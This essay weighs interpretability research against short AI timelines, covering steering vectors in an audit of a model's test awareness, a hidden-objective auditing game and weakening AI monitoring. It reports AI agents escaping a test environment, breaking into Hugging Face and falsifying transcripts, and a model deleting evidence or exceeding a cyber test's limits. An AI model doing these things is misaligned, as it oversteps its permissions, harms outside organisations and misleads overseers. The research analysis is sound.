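To meet a deadline of *T* years, *s* has to be smaller than *T*/*L*, no matter how fast everything else becomes. For a 24-year lag, the fixed share must be under about 42% with a ten-year deadline and under about 21% with a five-year deadline. Someone who hopes to compress a long lag into a short AI timeline is therefore assuming that only a small share of the work can't be sped up, as well as that the rest can be done much faster.

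The formula applies to parts done one after another. A programme that overlaps them can finish sooner, as the bomb project did with its two fuels and the vaccine makers did with their factories. The fixed share can also change. A long trial looked unavoidable for HIV drugs until regulators decided that dying patients could accept more risk. But people rarely know *s* in advance, because it includes the time scientists will spend looking for ideas they don't yet have.

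### How interpretability compares

Interpretability researchers have much better access to what they study than most laboratory scientists do. Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) compares the two fields. A neuroscientist can record only some of the neurons in a brain, and even a complete map of the connections wouldn't show how strong each one is. In an artificial network, researchers can read every weight, record how every neuron responds to millions of inputs, and switch off any neuron to see what changes. Small recordings are essentially instant, and many larger experiments take hours or days.

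The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons. The comparable early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Olah's group studied, have about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for people to examine each one. Researchers in different places can also work on the same network and build on each other's findings, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it.

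Interpretability tools also don't need clinical trials before they can be used. In the cancer data, skipping trials would remove only about 7 of the 41 years. But a trial shows fairly clearly whether a drug works, and researchers have no equally standard way to show that their explanation of a network is correct, so a wrong explanation can survive for longer.

Lack of money and attention is less of an obstacle for interpretability researchers than it was for Karikó, since the leading AI companies employ their own interpretability teams. These teams can also put findings to use very quickly, unlike a therapy that can't spread until thousands of therapists have been trained. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic used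 it while checking its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

People outside the companies can do less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of the tool for popular open models, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can study those models, some of which are very large, but they can't repeat the work on Claude because Anthropic keeps its weights private. Olah's point about everyone sharing one network doesn't hold for the most capable models, which safety researchers most want to understand.

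Those models also keep changing. A biologist can study a human protein for twenty years and expect it to stay much the same. An AI company may replace its model within months, and the new one may work differently in ways that matter. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Some tools also need rebuilding for each new model. The one that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built starts from copies of the model under study, so it has to be trained again.

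Some work can carry over from one model to the next, though. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that finetuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a purpose, reuses functions that the neurons already had. A description of a neuron may therefore still hold in the next version of a model, at least when that version is built from the previous one. It is less likely to hold in an entirely new model, where general findings about how networks are organised will probably carry over better than a catalogue of what each neuron does.

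The central concepts are the least settled. In 2019 Olah and Nick Cammarata found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across neurons that detect dogs. Their group presented it as an example of superposition, and much of the field accepted this and turned to sparse autoencoders.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the circuit, because no later part of the network uses the supposedly hidden car signal. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary design improvements and found that at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In preliminary checks of an open language model, roughly 90% of neurons had one main function when positive and negative activations were counted separately. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023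 had found that only 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model were interpretable.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Other researchers have reached compatible results by different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

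If this revision holds up, interpretability may be easier than its researchers had feared, and work that starts from individual neurons could move quickly. But the original reading stood for about seven years in a field where many experiments take less than a day. Better tools and better-designed networks helped change it, as did researchers' willingness to recheck a famous example. More computing power would have sped up the experiments, but it would not by itself have led anyone to re-examine that circuit.

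## How quickly have interpretability findings been put to use?

No study has measured payoff lags in interpretability as researchers have in medicine, but we can date a few individual cases. Steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and linear probes have each gone from a basic finding to use on a commercial AI model. Each lag below is the time between those two events.

### Steering vectors and the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

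In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues studied networks that represent each word as a list of numbers. When they subtracted the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and added those for "woman", the result was close to the numbers for "queen". The difference between male and female corresponded to a direction in the space of these numbers. The research was about representing language and had nothing to do with AI safety.

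Ten years later, Alexander Turner and colleagues did similar arithmetic on the activations of a language model, GPT-2 XL. They ran the model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference back while the model generated text. This made the text more affectionate without any further training.

In September 2025 Anthropic used steering vectors to check Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the technical report published with the model, describes a test of 100 invented scenarios in which the model can do something wrong and apparently get away with it. In one, the model can delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window when nobody is logging its actions. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved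 in none.

However, more than 80% of Sonnet 4.5's responses also included a remark that it seemed to be in a test. Good behaviour in a test that a model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, so the researchers tried to suppress the recognition and see whether the behaviour changed.

They collected 14 directions that might carry the model's awareness of being tested. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders. The other four were steering vectors made from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then pushed the model away from each direction in turn, at every position in the text:

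*a*′ = *a* − *c* × *v*

Here *a* is the model's normal activation, *v* is the direction, and *c* sets the strength of the push. If *c* is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The researchers chose *c* by trial and error and threw out garbled responses.

| Test of Sonnet 4.5 | Responses that mentioned being tested | Misbehaviour normally | Highest misbehaviour with awareness suppressed |
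|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8% that people usually quote is the highest rate in the range. Most of the directions gave rates between 1% and 5% or had no effect on misbehaviour. With only 100 scenarios, 8 bad outcomes are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

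Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which uses the audit as its leading example of useful work, wrote that the original tests were measuring awareness of evaluation instead of alignment. Anthropic, however, thought that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended only partly on recognising tests, and that the model had also really improved. On the sabotage test, for instance, Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40% of the time, far more than Sonnet 4.5 did even with its awareness suppressed. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* likewise reported that the results do not suggest the model is secretly misaligned.

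A possible confounder is that the steering itself caused the misbehaviour. A strong push could damage the model's reasoning, and when the steered model deleted the incriminating files, it didn't discuss whether it should, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. To check this, the researchers pushed the model along ten randomly chosen autoencoder features with equal force. It never misbehaved, so a push of that size isn't enough by itself to cause misbehaviour. The check is less informative about the prompt-pair vectors, because the researchers did not adjust those to the same size.

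A direction might also represent both awareness of tests and a disposition to behave well. Anthropic considered this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the feature labels referred to ethics, but it could not rule it out. One of the most effective features was labeled "Fake or suspicious content", and suppressing it could plausibly make a model less wary in general, whether or not it suspected a test.

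Sparse autoencoders had taken years of work by many people, and a vector from one pair of prompts did about as well. A likely reason is that the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Two prompts that differ only in whether the model is being tested produce mostly the same activations, so subtracting one set from the other removes nearly everything except that difference. An autoencoder has to divide up everything the model represents and isn't trained to find any particular concept. Its nearest features had labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream" and "Lessons or tests from fate or God", which are related to a safety test but not the same.

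The comparison wasn't fair, though, because the autoencoder features all had a standard size while the prompt-pair vectors varied. Some directions may have looked better only because they were applied more strongly. In a second experiment, with longer conversations run by an automated auditor, "Fake or suspicious content" was one of the two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The autoencoders had also shown that this feature became more active on misalignment tests as training went on. Researchers using a pair of prompts could have learned this only if they had already thought to look for it.

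### Sparse autoencoders

In September 2022, researchers at Anthropic set out the case for superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks and found that features overlapped only when each one was rarely active. This suggested undoing the overlap by looking for a description of the activations in which only a few features are active at a time.

Neuroscientists already had a method for that. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field had shown that describing photographs with as few active elements as possible yields elements that resemble the responses of cells in the brain's visual area. A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to a network's activations. Training it means making this quantity small:

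(error in rebuilding the activations) + *λ* × (total activity of the features)

A larger *λ* gives fewer active features, which are easier to read, but a less accurate copy of the original activations.

In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used sparse autoencoders to extract thousands of features from a one-layer language model, and people could interpret most of them. By May 2024, the company had extracted millions from the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation.

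The method thus went from toy networks to a commercial model in 20 months. But researchers can find features in a commercial model without having a use for them. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later concluded that it had measured its progress badly. The researchers had been competing to get a lower reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful, or what it would be useful for.

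The team learned more from trying to use the features. For example, they predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, because it would rely on meaningful concepts instead of accidental patterns. This was mostly false. Results were also poor for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. The team decided to give autoencoders lower priority in 2025, though it still rates them highly for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. For instance, autoencoders helped show that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place.

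The best test of that ability was a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim and asked other researchers to find it. They first gave the model invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it began exploiting others that they had never rewarded it for exploiting. Its aim had become to get high scores from the reward model, even at the user's expense.

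Four teams investigated without knowing any of this, and three found the hidden objective. The techniques that worked included searching through autoencoder features, attacking the model's behaviour and searching its training data. The fourth team failed. It could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

The game is good evidence that autoencoders can help people find an objective they don't already suspect, but weaker evidence that people need them, because other techniques also worked. The experimenters had also given the model its objective deliberately, using documents that an investigator could search. There might be no such documents for an objective that a model picked up by accident.

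The Sonnet 4.5 audit came six months after the auditing game and three years after the superposition paper. Since then, the activation-to-text tool that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 and work on individual neurons have begun to offer alternatives to autoencoders. If neurons turn out to be about as readable as autoencoder features, researchers will have put autoencoders to some practical use despite misjudging part of the problem autoencoders were meant to solve.

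### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The most common kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

To build a probe that detects requests for help with a cyberattack, engineers run the model on many requests they have labelled as attacks or as harmless. They then adjust the weights *w* and the constant *b* until attacks get high scores. Running the probe takes very little extra computation because the model already calculates its activations.

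In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes, simple classifiers that they attached to each layer of image-recognition networks to see how much information about the correct label they could extract there. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, describes how other researchers began turning this diagnostic technique into a safety monitor in 2023. By 2025, researchers had built probes that detect high-stakes conversations and signs of deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than a classifier that reads the text.

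Google has since put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, where they help detect misuse. This required some engineering, such as changing how a probe combines its readings across a long text, because probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. The researchers got the best accuracy for the money by pairing probes with a second language model, which can examine the cases that a cheap probe has difficulty classifying.

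The paper on Gemini came about ten years after Alain and Bengio's paper, but only about three years after the first safety monitors. For most of those ten years, language models weren't capable enough for anyone to worry about people using them for cyberattacks.

Probes don't help equally with every problem. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested them on hallucination, where a model makes something up. In every model above 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, the model's confidence in its own output predicted hallucination at least as well as the probe did. Steering the activations did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could warn of an error before the model had produced any text, which matters if the answer would be acted on immediately.

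Labeled examples of deception are also hard to get. Engineers can easily collect or write examples of people asking for help with an attack, but they have very few confirmed examples of a capable model deceiving its developers for reasons of its own. They therefore have to train deception probes on artificial cases and hope that real deception looks similar inside the network.

### The lags compared

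| Method | Older basic finding | First application to language models or safety | Use on a commercial model | Lag from older finding | Lag from first application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | Word arithmetic, 2013 | 2023 | Sonnet 4.5 audit, 2025 | 12 years | 2 years |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sparse coding of images, 1996 | 2023 | Sonnet 4.5 audit, 2025 | 29 years | 2 years |
| Linear probes | Diagnostic probes, 2016 | 2023 | Gemini, by January 2026 | About 10 years | About 3 years |

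As with the laser, the lag depends on the starting point, and for autoencoders 1996 is no more natural a choice than 2022.

The short lags matter for anyone with a short AI timeline. Two or three years is much faster than the late stages of drug development, as one would expect from a field with quick experiments and no clinical trials. But in each case researchers were applying an idea that someone had already worked out, often for another purpose. None of the three cases shows research on a new basic question about neural networks reaching practical use within three years of starting.

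The long lags are harder to interpret because some of the time passed before the problem existed. Nobody could have used a steering vector against test awareness in 2013, since no models noticed tests then. Google DeepMind's team considers the arrival of a model with a severe form of this behaviour a critical part of the Sonnet 4.5 work. More interpretability research in 2015 wouldn't have brought that model sooner, though it might have produced better tools by the time the model arrived.

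Three cases can't establish a typical lag, especially when they are among the field's best-known successes. They do show that partial understanding can be useful. Google, for example, can run a probe without knowing how Gemini represents a cyberattack.

### What the methods still can't do

The most demanding use would be to show that a model has no dangerous aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models is low. It claims that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.

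METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, though only as a best guess. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough to prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

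The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the company may have had better evidence that the reviewers didn't see. Still, an argument that depends on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. Interpretability would have to supply some of the evidence for a new argument, and the three methods above are a long way from doing so.

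Even the problem from the Sonnet 4.5 audit, that models can recognize when they are being tested, is unsolved. In its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) raised the possibility that the model's awareness of tests had weakened the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic's August report lists the same concern among its limitations.

In 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI investigated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because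 the newer models detected that they were being evaluated. Anthropic's researchers had tried to answer essentially the same question with steering vectors a year earlier.

Most monitoring of AI agents doesn't use their activations either. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI model reads another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening.

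An incident in July 2026 showed how much investigators depend on such text. AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened, mostly from about 1,300 transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents had successfully falsified parts of the text, all on a small scale. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.

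Nobody seems to have tried interpretability here, so the case doesn't show that interpretability failed. The investigators couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Existing tools might not have helped much anyway, since Google DeepMind's team finds that most of them work poorly on large models doing long tasks in complicated environments. A probe could have provided evidence other than the agents' own writing, but only if someone had trained it beforehand and was running it at the time.

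## How does a deadline change the value of slow research?

A research project can fail, succeed in time or succeed too late. If failure is worth nothing, the project's expected value is

*EV* = *p* × [*q* × *V*(early) + (1 − *q*) × *V*(late)]

Here *p* is the chance that the research yields something useful, and *q* is the chance, given that it does, that the payoff lag is shorter than the time left before transformative AI arrives. *V*(early) is the result's value if people can use it by then, and *V*(late) is its value if they get it afterwards.

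Suppose a slow project has a 20% chance of success and would be worth 100 if it came in time. A quick project has a 50% chance of success, is sure to finish in time and would be worth 10, so its expected value is 5. These numbers are invented for illustration. Let *q* be the chance that the slow project finishes in time. If late results are worthless, its expected value is 20 × *q*, so it is the better choice only when *q* is above 25%. If a late result keeps a quarter of its value, the slow project has an expected value of 5 even when it is certain to be late, so it is at least as good as the quick one for any *q*.

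### What medical lags would imply

Nobody has measured *q* for interpretability. Medicine has better records, and the study that found a median lag of 24 years also found that the middle half of treatments took 14 to 44 years. A lognormal distribution fits those figures fairly well. In such a distribution the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve, so a few lags are very long and none is below zero. The chance that a lag ends within *T* years is

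*q* = Φ[(ln *T* − ln 24) / 0.85]

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The 0.85 measures the spread and comes from the quartiles: (ln 44 − ln 14) / 1.35. For a ten-year deadline the bracket works out at −1.03, and about 15% of a bell curve lies below that.

The result depends heavily on how much of each lag can be compressed. Speeding up half of each lag fivefold would cut it to 60% of its original length, and doing so for all of it would cut it to 20%.

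| | Successes within 5 years | Successes within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 3% | 15% |
| Half of each lag goes 5 times faster | 11% | 33% |
| All of each lag goes 5 times faster | 52% | 81% |

If every step of the research went five times faster, five years would be enough for work that now takes 25. With a median payoff time of 24 years, the odds of a payoff before a five-year deadline would then be slightly better than even. A funder who doubled the time left would gain less than one who sped up the whole process fivefold.

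These percentages cover only successful projects, so *p* must account for all the failures. If one project in ten ever succeeds, and 15% of successes come within ten years, then 1.5% of all projects succeed within ten years. The 3% is less certain than the 15% because it depends on the shape of the curve well below the lowest quartile. Fitting the curve to only the lower half or only the upper half of the data gives values between about 2.5% and 4% instead of 3%.

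The lag also starts with the finding, not with the decision to look for it. If researchers need three years to make the finding, a ten-year deadline leaves seven years for it to pay off, and the chance that it does so without compression falls from 15% to 7%.

None of this necessarily applies to interpretability. A five-year deadline may hardly matter for findings that are as close to practical use as steering vectors and probes were in 2023. For new basic questions about neural networks, the medical figures could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

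### How much the forecasts disagree

Forecasts made in 2026 range from next year to the middle of the century, and they don't all describe the same event.

Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. One piece of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on three months of work inside the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

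Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He also puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil puts it at about 20%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving AI through better software alone, without many more chips or much more data.

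Even the more cautious forecasts have shortened. Erdil told Patel in a 2025 interview that he expected AGI to take another three decades, but his median for full automation is now 2040. At the other extreme, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

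The table treats each forecast as a deadline, counts the years from 2026 and applies the medical lags.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Years left | No compression | Half goes 5 times faster | All goes 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research, slightly more likely than not in 2027 | 1 | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 | 4 | 2% | 7% | 41% |
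| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation, median 2040 | 14 | 26% | 49% | 90% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, median 2050 if it arrives before 2100 | 24 | 50% | 73% | 97% |

If late results are worthless and there is no compression, a funder who accepts the expert panel's date should value a slow project well over twenty times as highly as a funder who accepts Patel's. With full compression, the ratio falls to a little over two, so people who expect AI to arrive soon can still defend slow research if they also expect that research to speed up enormously.

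But the table reduces each forecast to a single year. A funder should work out a project's value under each possible date, then average the results, weighted by the probability of each date.

### Should people plan for the short timelines?

Some people want to adjust those weights further. They argue that researchers should act as if AI will arrive soon, even if they think it probably won't, because their work would make more difference if it did. An essay on the blog Multiplier gives two main reasons, both from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its risks, so each person's work matters more. Researchers can also aim their work better, because they already know which companies are likely to build powerful AI and roughly what methods those companies will use.

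The first reason assumes that the earliest work in a field does the most good, which is often true because researchers tend to take the easy and important problems first. But if a problem needs a large team before anyone makes progress, having few colleagues is a handicap.

The essay tries to quantify the argument. Its author largely defers to Greenblatt's forecast, which gives about a 25% chance that companies will have fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Greenblatt expects people to make many of the most important decisions later. The author then multiplies the importance of the years before 2029 by three, because of the extra leverage, and divides the importance of the years after 2036 by three. These multipliers come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and the author concedes that they may be totally wrong.

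We can combine these weights with the medical lags by choosing a typical number of years for each period. The 20 years for the last period is a guess.

| When the decisions happen | Typical years left | Share of importance | Share after adjusting for leverage | Chance that an uncompressed lag is over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 1 | 15% | 44% | Under 0.1% |
| 2029–2032 | 4 | 25% | 24% | 2% |
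| 2033–2036 | 8 | 20% | 19% | 10% |
| After 2036 | 20 | 40% | 13% | 41% |

On importance alone, a successful finding made now would be ready in time for about 19% of what matters. Adjusting for leverage lowers that to about 8%. If half of each lag could go five times faster, the figures would be 33% and 15%. Leverage roughly halves the value of slow research in this example because it triples the importance of the years around 2028, before a slow project has produced a result.

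The essay applies the argument to a two-year master's degree in public policy that would make someone 40% more effective afterwards. The degree is worth taking if the person considers only when the important decisions will happen, but not after they adjust for leverage. According to the essay, research aimed at long timelines is a worse choice than the degree because researchers have to guess what AI development will look like by then. That objection is weaker for general findings about how networks are organised, which are more likely to hold for later models.

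Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor reply in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which compares three scenarios where companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept that work on AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from people) is more neglected if the date is 2027. But later dates give people longer to build up money, staff and understanding. The effective altruism community, which pays for much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

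They also think people usually overlook that preventing a takeover does more good if the future would otherwise go well. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover, and both rated the 2035 scenario highest. They worried more about a handful of people seizing power in the 2027 scenario, and about the greater influence of authoritarian governments in the 2045 scenario. Taylor estimated that the future would be 29% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and MacAskill estimated 54%. By these estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

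A threefold advantage for short timelines, as in the Multiplier essay, would easily meet that threshold. The reply mainly makes the leverage argument depend on who is acting. Forethought suggests that experienced researchers who can start immediately should concentrate on short timelines, whereas funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. MacAskill and Taylor call their note rough and say they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

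A funder who takes this advice and plans for 2035 still has only nine years. If the medical figures apply, 12% of successes would arrive by then with no speedup, and 29% would if half of each lag could be sped up fivefold.

Waiting to see which forecast is right also loses time, and more money later can't make up for it when one step of the research has to follow another. If AGI arrives in 2050, a successful finding made now would have a 50% chance of reaching use by then, but the same finding made in 2035 would have only a 29% chance. A funder who wants slow research to be ready if timelines are long has to pay for some of it while short timelines still look possible.

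### When a late result still has value

How much a shorter deadline matters depends on *V*(late), the value of results that arrive after it. Cutting a deadline from ten years to five removes about four-fifths of a slow project's value if late results are worthless, but only about a tenth if they keep half their value.

A late result could be worthless for safety if people have already lost control of AI, because they couldn't act on what they learned. They also may not need the result if AI has turned out to be safe anyway, or if someone has found another way to make it safe. The result keeps most of its value if AI is very capable but people still decide which models to build and use, and still aren't sure which ones to trust. Each new model would then need checking, so a method that arrived three years late could still help with later models.

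Greenblatt's weights put 40% of the importance after 2036, more than five years after the median date for automating AI research, so this middle period could be important. But its length probably depends on when AI research is automated. MacAskill and Taylor expect AI to improve more slowly after automation if automation comes late, which would give people longer to work with AI systems they can still control. If they are right, *V*(late) is lowest when the deadline is shortest, and a funder who uses the same *V*(late) for 2027 and 2045 will overrate slow research on the short timeline.

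Unfinished research might also keep some value through a handoff to AI researchers.

### Moving the deadline

AI companies partly control the deadline that others are trying to forecast. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wanted a check, like a medical scan, that could reliably find problems such as a tendency to deceive, even in very advanced models. He was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would reach that goal within five to ten years, but he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026 or 2027.

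Amodei dates the early era of mechanistic interpretability from 2014, so his bet implies a total of 16 to 21 years. That would be a little quicker than the median medical treatment, and the forecast isn't outlandish. Anthropic had a more ambitious goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

That year is now less than a month away, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published an assessment of how close it is to the goal. METR's October review of the company's risk report suggests that the goal is still some distance off. However, Amodei did not see the race as all or nothing, and thought each advance in interpretability would improve the odds. He also suggested that if controls on chip exports gave the United States a lead of a year or two over China, American companies could spend some of that time on interpretability before building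 more powerful systems.

By September 2026, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said this was because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. His plan starts with independent evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with countries such as China. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

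Extending a five-year deadline by two years would raise *q* from 3% to 7% for a successful finding with a medical lag, or from 11% to 20% if half of the lag could go five times faster. That roughly doubles the value of slow research, but most results would still arrive too late. For a finding that needs only two or three years of development, the same extension could determine whether it is ready in time. Pacing on the scale that Amodei describes would do more for engineering work already under way than for new basic research.

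Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or autonomous agents. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The comparison is less convincing for interpretability. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and probes on networks far simpler than today's models and later used both on commercial models, so extra time in 2023 might have been quite useful to them.

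*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Christiano would go further and pause progress on the algorithms behind the most advanced models until security and alignment are ready.

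To set the pace of AI development, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. As Kaplan (2026) describes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

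This differs from delaying the deadline by a year or two, because the deadline would depend on the research. Slow progress in understanding would delay more capable AI too. Under a strict version of the plan, *q* would be close to 1 for whatever work the milestone required, however long that work took. Interpretability would also become more valuable to the companies, which could not release better models without it.

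The proposal is far from that. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed shared limits on 30 November and wrote that the first one should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get all the leading developers to agree.

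Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but doubts that perplexity alone can support a limit. Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that uses rewards to teach skills such as writing code, so Kaplan argues that it misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game, and a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

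Other critics distrust the people making the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example on safety, Anthropic encourages its competitors to race too.

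The importance of interpretability would depend heavily on how the companies defined the milestone. "Understand and monitor" could mean knowing why a model behaves as it does, or having another model read its written reasoning. Companies can already do the latter, and if that were enough to pass a limit, they could keep building more capable models without waiting for interpretability.

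## Why do some researchers tie interpretability to measurable tasks?

Researchers who don't know how much time they have can still choose work that shows early on whether it is succeeding. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind gave this advice in December 2025, when they explained why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They asked other interpretability researchers to find measurable tasks on today's models and judge their methods by the results.

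### The premises

The team's main aim is for AGI to go well, and it wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It is unsure when AGI will arrive, but it takes the possibility of AGI in two to five years seriously enough to particularly value work that would be ready by then. Google DeepMind calls these early scenarios the most important ones to influence. They are also among the easiest to prepare for by experiment, because the first dangerous systems would probably resemble today's models.

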